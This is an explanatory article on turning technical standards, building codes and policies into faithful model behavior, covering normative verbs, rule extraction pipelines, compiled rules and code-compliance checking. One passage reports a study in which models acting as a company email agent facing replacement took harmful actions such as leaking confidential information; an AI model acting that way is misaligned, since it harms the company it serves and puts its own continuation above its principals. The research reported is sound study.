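# Translating Technical Standards into Faithful Model Behavior

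## Standards, clauses and the ways a model can be given them

A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements or recommendations for products, buildings, care or conduct. The best-known publisher is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Here, "standard" also covers building codes, clinical guidelines and statutes, which come from other authorities but serve a similar purpose. Standards are written in prose for trained readers, such as architects and nurses, who work out which parts apply to the case and act on them.

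Language models now read and apply some standards. A model may check a building design against a code, work out a baggage fee from an airline's conditions, or block an action that a company's policy forbids. In each case, the model's behavior can depart from the standard without anyone noticing. Errors can arise when a person or a model finds the requirements, writes them as rules, settles ambiguities and conflicts, or applies the rules.

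### What a standard contains

A clause is the smallest numbered passage of a standard that states a requirement, permission, definition or exception. The clause below comes from an invented building code, but it has the usual parts.

> Clause 7.2, Escape doors (invented). So that people can leave quickly in a fire, every escape door shall have at least the clear width in Table 3. Clear width means the narrowest free width of the doorway with the door fully open, measured by the method in Standard M. This requirement does not apply to doors within a dwelling. An escape door should open in the direction of escape. A two-leaf door may provide this width.

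| People who rely on the door (Table 3, invented) | Minimum clear width |
|---|---|
| Up to 60 | 850 mm |
| More than 60 | 1,050 mm |

The first sentence states a purpose and then a requirement. The purpose explains the requirement but doesn't replace it, so as worded, an 800 mm door fails even if everyone would get out in time. The numbers are in the table, so a program given only the sentences would have a requirement for a minimum but not its value. The definition also affects results, because a doorway that measures 900 mm between its frames can have a clear width of 840 mm once the open door takes up part of the gap.

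The exception exempts doors within a dwelling only from the width requirement, so the recommendation on opening direction still applies to them. The last sentence is a permission, and it makes clear that a single leaf does not have to supply the whole width.

Standard M is a reference to another document, and real standards contain many of these. ISO shares its procedural and drafting rules, the ISO/IEC Directives, with the International Electrotechnical Commission. In the 2026 text of Part 1 from JISC/JSA (2026), the Japanese standards bodies, the definition of a "project" refers to clause 3.1.1 of the 2021 edition of Part 2. Because this reference is dated, it stays fixed to that edition. An undated reference follows the newest edition, so a clause that contains one can change in effect while its own wording stays the same.

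### Shall, should and may

A clause's normative force, or how binding it is, depends on a few verbs. Part 2 of the Directives defines them, and Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015) tabulate the definitions for KAN, a German body concerned with occupational safety in standards. "Shall" marks a requirement, from which no deviation is permitted. "Should" recommends one possibility among several, or advises against one. "May" gives permission. In exceptional cases, the drafting rules also allow substitutes, such as "is to" for "shall" and "it is recommended that" for "should", so a search for the three verbs alone will miss some provisions.

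Under clause 7.2, an office door with 840 mm of clear width breaks the standard. An office door that opens against the direction of escape doesn't break it, but the designer should have a reason for that choice.

A recommendation can still have legal weight. Miesner and Mattiuzzo warn that if a claim arises, judges and contractual partners may conclude that a party knew of content not worded as a requirement and had to follow it. They advise committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary, and to consider leaving the content out if it isn't.

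The meaning of "must" depends on who publishes the standard. In ISO and IEC documents, it marks a constraint from outside the standard, such as a law. OASIS, a consortium that publishes software standards, follows an internet convention in which "MUST" in capitals states a requirement of the document itself. In one of its examples, the names of extra query options that a web service supports "MUST NOT" begin with a dollar sign or an at sign. Under OASIS guidelines, "must" in lower case may only indicate an intended effect. A human or machine translator that gives the word the same meaning everywhere will misread either ISO and IEC documents or OASIS ones.

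### A number to meet or a result to achieve

Clause 7.2 is prescriptive because it fixes a number, and checking a door means comparing two widths. A performance clause fixes a result and leaves the means to the designer. A performance version, also invented, might read, "Escape doors shall allow everyone in the room to leave within two minutes of an alarm." Checking that requires estimating how many people will be there, how fast they walk and where they will queue, and two competent engineers may choose different assumptions. The ISO/IEC rules favor performance requirements where they are practicable, because a fixed dimension can rule out a new design that works just as well. But performance requirements are harder to verify, and harder still when they contain a word such as "adequate", which takes judgment to apply.

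Governance documents vary widely in how many of their rules can be checked as pass or fail. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that turns such documents into structured rules, with separate fields for scope, conditions, exceptions, the requirement and the evidence that would show compliance. A language model then tagged each rule as testable if an objective pass-or-fail check existed for it. In the HIPAA Privacy Rule, the US regulation on health data, 85.7% of 77 distinct rules were testable, compared with 33.3% of 51 in Articles 8 to 15 of the EU's AI Act and 58.8% of 427 across all four documents in the study. The tags are a model's judgments, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap between the two laws is too large for tagging noise alone to explain.

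### Three ways from text to behavior

The simplest way is to put the text in the prompt, the input a model receives with each question. *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) calls this policy-as-prompt. For the escape door, the prompt would hold clause 7.2, its table, Standard M and a description of the door. The model interprets the text anew for each question. Anyone with access to the prompt can check that the text is complete and current, and updating it means pasting in the new edition. It is much harder to see how the model interpreted "within a dwelling" in a particular case. The model can write an explanation, but that explanation is also model output and may not match the process that produced the verdict.

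A model that interprets a policy afresh each time can also give different answers to the same case. In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026), who work at the company Plurai, ran the same samples five times through two large reasoning models, each with the whole policy in its prompt. The five runs disagreed on 37% of samples with GPT-5.5 and 26% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. When smaller models ran a compiled version of the policy, the figure was 5–7%, and accuracy was slightly higher. Mazza and Levi chose a task on which consistent answers are hard to get: identifying which tiles on a financial dashboard a user's message referred to. This is very different from applying a building code, and the size of the effect may not carry over to a clause like 7.2, where a single comparison often decides the case.

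The second way is to compile the standard: a person or a model writes it out as rules, and a program runs them. *SCOPE* is one version. Its rules are Python code that calls small models for narrow questions and computes counts and thresholds exactly. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), on in-car assistants, has a worked example for a policy about air conditioning. Whenever the assistant switches the air conditioning on, it has to close every window that is more than 20% open. The compiled rule has these parts:

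- the trigger, which is the command that switches on the air conditioning;
- a command that reads the window positions, with a pattern that matches each window's field;
- a comparison ("greater than") and a threshold (20);
- the obligation, which is a command to close each window that matched.

If the system cannot validate the details of that last command, it drops the executable form and keeps the rule only as advice. This avoids sending the car an invalid command, but it also weakens the rule, roughly from "shall" to "should", for a reason unrelated to the policy author's intent.

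Most of the interpretation in a compiled system happens once, before any case arrives, and people can inspect the result. A fire engineer can read the compiled clause 7.2 line by line and object that the dwelling exception is missing. Writing the rules still involves interpretation, though. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), a system that translates access policies into Rego, a language for policy rules, can produce different valid code from the same text on repeated runs. Some interpretation also happens later, because the rules need facts about each case. In the method of Nair and colleagues, a strong model writes the policy as a logic program once. For each query, a second model fills in a fixed form with the relevant facts, without seeing the policy. A solver, a program that works out which conclusions are consistent with the rules and the facts, then derives the outcome. For an escape door,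 the second model would have to decide from a floor plan whether the door lies within a dwelling, and the rules can't correct a wrong answer.

A mistake in a compiled rule recurs in every case the rule applies to. On income tax questions, Nair and colleagues got 31% correct with each of four models filling in the form. The models differed greatly in strength, so their identical scores suggest that the shared program was the limit, and the paper acknowledges gaps in coverage in some of its domains. Omissions are especially hard to spot. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a compiler that turns written policies into gates, which are checks that an AI agent's action must pass before it goes ahead. The compiler drew candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of an airline's policy and 8 of the 12 sections of a retailer's. A clause missing from both the compiled rules and the hand-written reference rules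 is neither enforced nor measured. The agent's success rate did not reveal a problem. It completed 47.6% of the airline tasks with 10 compiled rules, compared with 42.8% with 16 hand-written rules, but there were only 50 tasks, too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

The third way is to train the model on the standard, or on decisions derived from it. In *Deliberative alignment* (2024), OpenAI taught its o-series models the text of its safety specifications and trained them to reason about the relevant passages before answering. Researchers have also applied training to building codes. *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding good outputs.

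Interpretation then happens during training, and example decisions may not determine which interpretation the model learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with a toy experiment about cheese. They trained two copies of a small model, each on documents about a different specification of its values. In one specification, certain cheese preferences followed from a liking for affordable things, and in the other from a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. The first copy consistently chose the more affordable items in art, transportation and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on political questions. By the same logic, a model trained on a thousand approved and rejected office doors would have no way to learn that dwellings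 are exempt.

The developer can inspect the training documents but can't look up the dwelling exception in the trained model. An outsider can only test the model on cases and look at its answers. Datla and colleagues object that each policy change needs new data and new training, and that there is no straightforward way to verify compliance with each obligation. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) similarly criticizes memorizing a fixed specification when specifications vary between applications and change over time. Both works propose alternatives to training, so they have an interest in criticizing it, but the problem they describe does apply to a code that changes every few years.

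### What makes a translation faithful

A translation is faithful if it gives the result the standard requires in every case the standard covers, and shows where the standard leaves the result open. This definition applies to all three ways of giving a model a standard, whether or not there are written rules.

An office door might have 900 mm of clear width, serve 40 people and open inward, against the direction of escape. The faithful output is a pass on width, with a note that the door departs from a recommendation. A program that rejects the door has treated "should" as "shall". The front door of a flat might be 800 mm wide and open onto a shared staircase. Clause 7.2 doesn't settle whether that door is "within" a dwelling, so a faithful translation refers the question to a person with the authority to answer it.

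Nair and colleagues found a real case of this in an airline's baggage rules, which didn't make clear which bag counted as the free one when a passenger's bags had different weights. For 94 of 300 queries, the solver found two or three valid ways to apply the rules, so they added an instruction to pick the cheapest. The airline may well do the same, but the programmers made that choice, and a traveler who sees only the final fee can't tell that a choice was made.

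Quoting a standard correctly is a much weaker achievement than translating it faithfully. In the same study, the comparison models had the full airline rules in their prompts, yet the best got only 38% of the total costs exactly right, and the other three got between 1% and 7%. The best model's score fell to 27% under six kinds of rewording meant to preserve the meaning, such as a cheerful tone or added distractions. These were open-weight models, which developers publish for download, and they were well short of the strongest available. GPT-5.5, reading whole policies in the *SCOPE* tests, scored between 0.82 and 0.94 on four quite different tasks. The 38% is therefore not an estimate of what current models can do with a rulebook, but it does show that a model can have the full text and still often fail to apply it correctly.

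A model can behave safely without applying a standard correctly. A checker that required every door to be 1,200 mm wide, even in homes, would never approve a door that was too narrow, but it would be wrong about most buildings. Li and colleagues tested models in the role of a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced. Their training method cut the rate of harmful actions, such as leaking confidential information, from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. This large gain in safety doesn't show whether either model could apply a width table. In the experiments of Nair and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B sorted workplace situations into safe and unsafe under a personnel policy with 96% accuracy, but it got 1% of the costs right when given the airline's rules in its prompt without a worked example.

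## Finding the requirements in a standard

Before anyone can write clause 7.2 as a rule, a person or a program has to find it in the document, separate its requirement from its recommendation and permission, and collect the definition, table and outside standard that the requirement depends on. Researchers call this step extraction. It usually produces one record per requirement. For the first row of Table 3, the record might look like this:

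| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | Clause 7.2, first sentence; Table 3, first row |
| Scope | Escape doors |
| Condition | Up to 60 people rely on the door |
| Requirement | Clear width of at least 850 mm |
| Definition | Narrowest free width with the door fully open |
| Exception | Doors within a dwelling |
| Evidence | Measurement by the method in Standard M |

Such a record is an intermediate representation, a structured form between the prose and the final rule. Later steps work from the records, so a rule engine can't restore an exception that extraction missed.

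### From pages to binding clauses

A long standard has to be split into pieces that a model can handle one at a time. Datla and colleagues tried three sizes in their Policy→Tests pipeline. Single sentences produced incomplete rules when a qualifier stood in the next sentence. Overlapping windows of several sentences kept the context but led the model to restate the same rule. Whole paragraphs worked best. In clause 7.2, a sentence-by-sentence split would separate "This requirement does not apply to doors within a dwelling" from the requirement it limits.

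In *De Jure*, Guliani, Gill and colleagues (2026) split the text at legal markers such as "§" and "Article", so that each piece is a whole provision. They also ran the pieces from Policy→Tests through their own pipeline, on the same part of the HIPAA rules. With the Policy→Tests pieces, scores for headings, citations and dates were lower (4.64 out of 5, compared with 4.97), but scores for the rules themselves were nearly the same (4.59 and 4.60). A model gave all these scores. If they are right, better splitting mainly helps a reader trace a rule to its source.

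The next task is to separate binding clauses from explanation. Policy→Tests has an optional filter that looks for verbs of obligation, exception cues, named actors, numbers and deadlines. The filter saves money, but it can miss obligations that have no such cue or run across several bullet points. De Jure leaves the decision to the model, which returns an empty result for any section it classifies as non-binding. If the purpose sentence in clause 7.2 is wrongly treated as a requirement, the checker has to decide whether people can leave "quickly". If the width sentence is wrongly treated as background, doors that are too narrow will pass the check.

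Neither pipeline has a category for recommendations. The Policy→Tests filter labels a clause as an obligation, prohibition, exception, exemption, definition or other. De Jure has ten named rule types, including permission, plus "other". "An escape door should open in the direction of escape" must therefore be labeled "other" or an obligation, and the output shows that it is a recommendation only if a free-text field keeps the word "should". Datla and colleagues list blurred distinctions between "may", "should" and "shall" among their pipeline's failures.

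### Definitions, references and tables

A requirement without its definitions can look complete and still give wrong results. Without the definition of clear width, a program may measure between the door frames and pass a door that is too narrow. The Policy→Tests filter gives definitions less weight because they rarely state obligations. De Jure extracts them separately, including negative ones ("X does not include Y"), and its prompt instructs the model to write two entries when a sentence both defines a term and exempts someone. But the model reads each section separately, so if clause 3 defines "clear width" and clause 7.2 uses it, someone still has to link the definition to the requirement.

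Cross-references cause a similar problem. Bolton, Sheikhfathollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Document Retrieval Augmented Fine-Tuning (DRAFT) for safety-critical software assessments*, built a tool for independent assessors, who judge whether a project has followed the relevant safety standard. They collected every "shall" statement in the railway software standard EN 50128, split the long ones and turned each into a question about whether the project's documents contain evidence of compliance. With some additions from internal guidance, this gave 577 questions, about 15% of which referred to another section or annex. One question was whether there was a verification report that met the general requirements in 6.2.4.13, which a model can't judge without seeing that section. When preparing the training data, the team used a program to find such references by their pattern and attach the text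 they pointed to. De Jure records a reference as a citation, with an optional summary, but doesn't fetch the text.

The DRAFT tool runs two searches for each question, one in the project's documents and one in the standard, and gives the model four passages from each. An earlier version often treated the standard's text as project documentation. This is a serious error in an assessment, because a requirement for test reports doesn't show that anyone wrote them. Bolton and colleagues therefore trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on examples that mixed relevant and irrelevant passages. The material came from 13 real projects with 9,220 pages, and they set one project aside for testing.

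The preprint's abstract reports a 7% improvement in correctness over the untrained model, while the abstract of the journal version, by Bolton, Sheikhfathollahi and colleagues (2026), reports an improvement without a figure. The test used one project and an old, small model, so the result is weak evidence of how much this training would help a current system. Their method of building the questions is more widely useful, but it collects only "shall" statements and so leaves out every recommendation.

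Tables are the least examined part of extraction. Policy→Tests treats a table as a separate piece, and De Jure's file converter preserves the table's layout. Neither study separately measures whether the right number ends up in the right rule. For clause 7.2, a program has to connect the words "Table 3" to the table and keep each width with its condition. If a record requires 1,050 mm but omits the condition "more than 60", every ordinary 900 mm office door would fail the check.

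### Policy→Tests and its human check

Policy→Tests asks a model to fill in a record in a small rule language. The scope field names who must act, what kind of data is involved and in what context. Other fields give the hazard the rule guards against and the severity of a breach. The evidence field stays empty unless the clause names a specific item, such as a report. A separate field lists ways to check compliance, such as inspecting logs, configuration settings or a formal statement. Each record also includes its citation and a passage number. The paper's appendix prints a reduced version of the language that has no fields for conditions or exceptions and allows no extra fields, so anyone who copied it would lose the dwelling exception.

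A second model call then reviews the record for problems such as an empty scope or a requirement that conflicts with its exceptions, and a repair step makes the smallest edit that fixes them. One optional check uses a solver to find contradictory rules, and another rewords the clause slightly to see whether the result changes. Finally, the pipeline merges duplicates.

Merging similar rules can remove a requirement. Datla and colleagues give an example from Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, which sets conditions for using sensitive personal data to detect bias. One extracted rule requires providers to verify and document that other data would not be enough. Another requires them to state in their records of processing activities why the sensitive data were necessary and alternatives would not work. The pipeline merged the two, and the paper presents this as correct because both express one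 obligation. But a provider could do the first check properly, document it elsewhere and leave the reasons out of the processing records. A program with only the first rule would not detect the omission.

The AI Act, the HIPAA Privacy Rule, Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and the AI risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, account for 385 of the study's 427 rules. The other 42 come from a fifth set that the paper doesn't name. To measure quality, two people independently marked the passages that contained rules and filled in the fields, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The two raters agreed well on whether a passage contained a rule, with a kappa of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), but less well on who had to act (0.63 on a similar measure). Clause 7.2 has the same difficulty, since it specifies what a door must be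 like but not whether the architect, builder or owner is responsible.

| Document | Marked passages | Passages with a matching rule | Similarity of fields (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 20 | 55% | 0.24 |
| NIST framework | 33 | 71% | 0.26 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 43 | 76% | 0.26 |
| Microsoft standard | 71 | 75% | 0.30 |

A passage counts as matched if the pipeline drew any rule from it, even a wrong one. The last column compares the rules' content with the human records, and its low figures don't support the abstract's statement that the rules "closely match strong human baselines". Missed passages and differences in wording may partly explain these figures. However, in a separate experiment, GPT-5-mini with review and repair covered 94% of passages but reached a similarity of only 0.39. Similarity was lower for conditions (0.43) than for requirements (0.56). It was 0.93 for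 exceptions, possibly because most rules have no exceptions and two empty fields count as a match.

Review and repair raised GPT-5-mini's score for identifying who had to act, from 0.54 to 0.66. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the same steps lowered coverage from 89% to 80% and the similarity of requirements from 0.40 to 0.27. The paper's text says that coverage improved with both models, but its table shows otherwise.

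Running the pipeline on the four documents cost about $20 in model fees, while the same work would take an estimated 32 to 51 hours of expert time. At this level of accuracy, its output could serve as a first draft for an expert, who would still have to correct the listed rules and look for missing ones.

### De Jure and its model judge

De Jure tries to do without human reference records. Guliani and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard tested it on the US Investment Advisers Act, the HIPAA Privacy Rule and the AI Act. For each section, a model extracts the heading and dates, the definitions and the rules. It breaks each rule into nine parts, including the action, its conditions, time limits and other constraints, exceptions, penalties and the exact source sentence.

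A different model, Cohere's Compass, then scores the heading and dates on 6 criteria, the definitions on 5 and each rule on 8. The criteria include completeness, faithfulness to the source and absence of invented content. If any of these three parts averages under 90%, the first model tries again with Compass's scores and comments in its prompt. After at most three attempts, the pipeline keeps the version with the highest score, even if that is still under 90%. The pipeline repairs definitions before rules because errors in definitions can spread into the rules.

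On the Investment Advisers Act, four extraction models averaged between 4.74 and 4.85 out of 5, and the two models tested on all three texts averaged at least 4.71 on each. Completeness of individual rules scored lower, at 4.06 to 4.27 on the Investment Advisers Act, while avoidance of invented content scored 5.00. In a test with a small model, allowing two retries instead of one raised the score for definitions by 1.25 points.

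No person checked these scores. The pipeline selects the version that the judge scores highest and then reports the judge's score for it, so anything the judge misses affects both the selection and the measurement. Guliani and colleagues argue that the judge makes real distinctions, because scores fell in the order they expected, from the most regularly structured text to the least. This is some evidence that the judge responds to difficulty, but the whole range was only 0.14 points, and the ordering doesn't show that a lawyer would agree with the scores.

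A comparison with Policy→Tests provides somewhat better evidence. A model wrote 100 questions about HIPAA, and another model answered them using rules from each pipeline. A model judge preferred the answers based on De Jure's rules in 74% of comparisons when the system retrieved one rule per question, and in 84% when it retrieved ten. The judge saw each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first answer. De Jure's fuller records seem to help a system answer questions, but the comparison included no expert answers, so it doesn't show how many of the preferred answers were correct.

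### What the judge can miss

The judge's largest weakness is that it misses omitted requirements, because it sees the source section and one extracted rule at a time. If a section contains five requirements and the model extracts four of them correctly, all four pass and the fifth is not scored. If the model wrongly considers a section non-binding, the judge never sees that section.

The instructions also class a missing condition or constraint as only a minor completeness issue, although another criterion mentions the loss of critical qualifiers. This is lenient, because such details can decide a case. In clause 7.2, omitting the condition "more than 60 people" would change the required width by 200 mm.

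Averaging can also hide a serious error. A rule can earn up to 5 points on each of eight criteria and needs 36 of the 40 to pass. It could score 1 for accuracy, which covers whether it is an obligation or a permission, and still pass with full marks on everything else. The team tried a stricter version that repaired every rule that scored under 4 on any criterion. The average quality was the same, but an average can't show whether the stricter version caught more of these errors.

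The paper's own example of a successful repair contains an error of this kind. Under the HIPAA security rules, organizations "may use any security measures" that let them reasonably implement the standards. The first extraction summarized this as "must implement security measures", and the judge scored it 55% because the summary was too short and the rule type was wrong. The repair lengthened the summary but kept "must", and it changed the rule type to "definition-application", although "permission" was available. The repaired version passed with 90% and full marks for accuracy. Organizations do have a duty to protect data, but it comes from a neighboring paragraph. The quoted sentence lets them choose how to do it, and the record wrongly presents that choice as another duty.

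### Finding planted errors in Chinese standards

A more demanding test is to hide known errors in standards and ask models to find them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents*. Their benchmark, GB/T-Bench, is named after the prefix of China's voluntary national standards. They planted 7,306 errors of 25 types in 488 documents, about 15 in each. Simple programs inserted the formatting errors, and language models wrote the subtler ones under fixed rules. To get credit for finding an error, a model had to name the correct section, error group and exact type.

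Two experts and three trained graduate students, working on a separate sample of the documents, found 83% of the errors. GPT-5.5 found 51%. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly ahead at 52%, but its document-level results are all multiples of 1/46, which suggests that it ran on only 46 documents. Wang and colleagues break down the models' results by group:

| Group | Typical planted errors | Found by GPT-5.5 | Range over 14 models |
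|---|---|---|---|
| Structure (6 types) | Wrong heading format or annex label | 72% | 25–76% |
| Scope (3 types) | Text covers products outside the stated scope | 82% | 33–82% |
| Normative force (7 types) | "Should" or "may" in place of "shall" | 42% | 13–42% |
| Terminology (5 types) | Undefined term, or two terms for one concept | 19% | 12–26% |
| References (4 types) | Cited standard missing from the reference list | 44% | 32–60% |

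The structure figures are hard to interpret because the six types in the paper's list of errors differ from the six in the models' prompt, though the other lists match.

Three of the errors in normative force weaken a clause by replacing "shall" with "should" or "may", or "shall not" with "should not". A fourth turns a recommendation into a requirement. The rest are "must" used for "shall", vague phrases such as "as far as possible", and a verb that clashes with the content, as when a safety requirement uses "may". Some of these errors may be impossible to find. If someone changed "shall" to "should" in a clause about the color of a label, the remaining text might give no sign of it. The paper has no human score for this group alone, so it is unclear how much of the gap a careful expert could close.

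Terminology is a clearer weakness, because much of the evidence is in the document. The five types of terminology error are an undefined term, a defined term that the text never uses, a use that conflicts with the definition, several names for one concept, and a gap in the numbering. Finding the first four means comparing the definitions with the whole text, and the best model found only 26%. An extraction model needs the same skill to attach the right definition to a requirement. But reviewing a standard is a different task from extracting its rules, so these percentages aren't error rates for extraction.

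Reference errors include missing, unnecessary and wrongly ordered entries, as well as sources mentioned only in a note or example but listed as binding. The best score on these errors, 60%, came from an older Qwen model that found only 27% of all errors. It may have been good at references, or it may have reported many reference errors, and the main results don't include a count of false alarms. In the paper's combined score, 100 false alarms in one document lead to a reduction of only 7.5%.

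An ordinary program can find most reference errors by comparing two lists. Wang and colleagues included such a program in a larger review system, GB/T-Reviewer, alongside model calls that each check for one group or type of error. With GPT-5.5, the system found 73% of all errors, compared with 51% for a single prompt. When they removed the part that reads the whole document for every kind of error, the system found only about 42%, so the specialized checks did not replace a full reading.

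### Marking requirements as people write them

Much of this work would be unnecessary if standards came with their requirements already marked. IEC/ISO's brochure *SMART* says that most of the two organizations' documents can be read only by humans. It describes their joint program of the same name, short for "Standards Machine Applicable, Readable and Transferable", which grades documents by how much a computer can do with them. According to ISO, a computer can identify requirements and recommendations at Level 3 and work with their meaning at Level 4.

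The SMART programme still needs a form of extraction for existing standards. ISO's *SMART programme update* (2024) shows converted content as "unverified" until experts have validated it, a human check that De Jure leaves out.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are aiming for Level 3 in new documents. Their *SMART Standards* describes a process in which the experts who write a standard tag each passage as a requirement, permission, example and so on. A committee that knows whether it meant "shall" or "should" can record that, so nobody has to infer it later. Even with Level 3 tags, a program would still have to work out what "within a dwelling" means, and the experts can choose the wrong tag just as they can choose the wrong verb.

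CEN and CENELEC delivered the first part of the process, from drafting to public comment, in January 2025 and planned to extend it to publication by the end of that year. They accept only a small number of projects because the process still takes manual work. It doesn't yet cover amendments or harmonized standards, which companies use to show that their products comply with EU law.

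## Writing clauses as executable rules: building codes

A record of clause 7.2 lists what the clause requires, but a program can't check a door with it yet. Someone has to turn the words into comparisons and connect them to data about a particular building. Madireddy, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling*, divide automated building-code checking into four stages:

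1. **Interpret the rule.** A person or a model rewrites the clause in a form that a program can run.
2. **Prepare the building model.** This is a digital version of the building that holds the shapes of its doors, walls and rooms, along with properties such as their materials. The program needs each door's width and the number of people who rely on it.
3. **Run the check.** The program applies the rule to every door.
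4. **Report.** The program lists the doors that fail, ideally with the clause and the measurement.

Most research concentrates on the first stage, but the second can also take a lot of manual work. Designers leave out properties or enter them wrongly, and someone has to correct the model before the check can run.

### Clause 7.2 in code

The width requirement takes only a few lines of pseudocode, an informal outline of a program:

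```
for each escape door D:
    if D is within a dwelling:        report NOT APPLICABLE
    else if any data are missing:     report NO RESULT
    else:
        limit = 850 if people(D) <= 60 else 1050
        if clear_width(D) >= limit:   report PASS
        else:                         report FAIL
```

The hardest part is computing `clear_width`. The clause defines clear width, but the building model may contain only a number the designer typed in, the size of the frame, or a 3D shape of the closed door. *ARCHER* (Anand, Tan et al., 2026) shows how much the choice of measurement method matters, using a parking lot that must be 2.4 m wide and 4.8 m long. A stored width is wrong if nobody updated it after a design change. An outline of the lot seen from above works for a skewed lot but not for one drawn only as painted lines, and the reverse is true of the smallest rectangle around the shape.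 None of the four methods the paper compares gives the clear width when a column stands in the way.

The words "at least" mean that a door of exactly 850 mm passes, so the comparison is `>=`, not `>`. But rounding can turn 850 mm into 849.9999 mm, so a programmer may add a small tolerance. A program that the ARCHER system generated for motorcycle parking uses a tolerance of 5 mm, far more than rounding requires. A lot 1.196 m wide passes a 1.2 m minimum, and the report describes it as "meeting the minimum size". With the same tolerance, an 846 mm escape door would pass.

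A limit can also differ between the imperial and metric editions of a standard. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Building Code Review*, point out that a US building energy standard sets a threshold at 25,000 square feet in one edition and 2,300 square meters in the other. But 25,000 square feet is about 2,323 square meters, so a building of 2,310 square meters is over the metric threshold and under the imperial one. A program that just converts the units will get one of the two editions wrong.

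The pseudocode also treats every door as either within a dwelling or not. The front door of a flat, which opens onto a shared staircase, needs a third option. ARCHER's MANUAL_CHECK label passes such cases to a person. Its other labels are PASS, FAIL, NA for exempt elements and ALERT for missing or invalid data.

Missing data need their own label. If the program skips a door with no recorded width, the list of failures looks the same as if the door had passed. If it fails the door, the designer may widen a doorway that only needed measuring. The order of the tests also affects whether missing data trigger a warning. The pseudocode checks for the dwelling exception first, so a bedroom door with no occupancy figure doesn't trigger one. The motorcycle program checks most of the data first, so it can raise an alert about an electric-vehicle bay that is exempt from the size rule.

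Clause 7.2 also allows a two-leaf door to provide the width, so `clear_width` has to measure the width with both leaves open. The clause's recommendation on opening direction is missing from the pseudocode and would need its own line.

### How many clauses a program can check

Clause 7.2 is a fairly easy case because it contains numbers. Researchers have tried to estimate how much of a building code is "machine-interpretable", meaning that a computer could process it as a rule. In the largest survey here, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Text Classification-Based Approach for Evaluating and Enhancing the Machine Interpretability*, trained a model to sort clauses from Chinese codes into seven categories, mostly according to where the necessary data would come from:

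| Category | Example or description | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Wall height, stored in the building model | 1 |
| Indirect | Distance between exits, which a program can calculate | 1 |
| Method | Use of natural ventilation, which needs extra data or expertise | 0.5 |
| Reference | Values in a table, formula or other clause | 0.5 |
| General | Doors and windows should "meet the requirements for use" | 0 |
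| Term | A definition | 0 |
| Other | Mostly construction and maintenance | 0 |

More than 150 codes scored 34.4% on average. The score includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of clauses a program can check. For example, a code in which every clause referred to a table would score 50%. Under this scheme, the width sentence in clause 7.2 would get half a point, and the definition it depends on would get none.

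A test on China's fire code for buildings suggests that some clauses labeled "hard" are easier to translate than the label implies. An older translation program got 68% of 1,004 sentences right. After Zheng and colleagues removed the 255 sentences that their model classified as hard, the program got 72% of the rest right. If both figures are shares of the sentences tried, the program had correctly translated roughly 140 of the removed sentences.

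Estimates for other texts range from 14% to 47%. Zheng and colleagues collected all the estimates below except the Portuguese one, which Mendonça, Manzione and Hjelseth (2020) quote from an earlier survey.

| Text | Share | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean requests for building design proposals | 14% | Sentences a computer can interpret |
| Fire safety rules for houses in England and Wales | 19.7% | Clauses with obviously checkable information |
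| International Building Code | 32.6% | Sentences with high or moderately high "computability" |
| Portugal's accessibility code | About 38% | Requirements a program could verify directly |
| UK healthcare building rules | 47% | Requirements that fit into a logical rule |

The criteria differ too much to compare countries. The criterion for the International Building Code, a model code from a US-based body, concerns language more than building data. In *Clustering-based Approach for Building Code Computability Analysis*, Zhang and El-Gohary analyzed 6,608 sentences from the code and a local amendment. A sentence ranked higher if it was short and simple and named a measurable property and a quantity, and lower if it contained restrictions or references. The ranking predicted the performance of one extraction program, which scored at least 95% on the most computable types of sentence and at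 most 80% on the least computable. But that program relied on hand-written language patterns, and the same sentences may not be difficult for a newer model.

### From hand-coded rules to GPT-3.5

For decades, programmers wrote the rules by hand. This works well for stable calculations, and many commercial checkers still use hand-written rules. Dimyadi (2020), in a case study of the New Zealand Building Code, describes the approach as costly to maintain because regulations change often. Users usually can't see how such a checker works, so an architect who disagrees with a result may have no way to find out how the program measured a door, for example.

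Later methods gave building experts more control. Alnuzha (2025) describes RASE, in which people mark the requirement, applicability, selection and exceptions in the text, and a visual language for drawing rules as diagrams. People still had to interpret the text clause by clause, and New Zealand alone has more than 600 building-related standards.

A language model can also make existing hand-coded rules easier to use. Wan and colleagues connected one to COMcheck, the US Department of Energy's checker for building energy codes. When a user asked how much lighting power a 500-square-meter bank was allowed, the model worked out the inputs and COMcheck calculated the answer, 3,019 watts. The model couldn't change COMcheck's formula, though it could still misread the question.

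Fuchs, Witbrock and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models for the Interpretation of Building Regulations*, had GPT-3.5 write the rules itself. The target format was LegalRuleML, which divides a rule into conditions and conclusions and marks each conclusion as an obligation, permission or prohibition. For example, a clause requires a floor waste, a type of drain, to have a minimum diameter of 40 mm. In a compact version of the format, it becomes:

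```
if(exist(floorWaste)), then(obligation(greaterThanEqual(floorWaste.diameter, 40 mm)))
```

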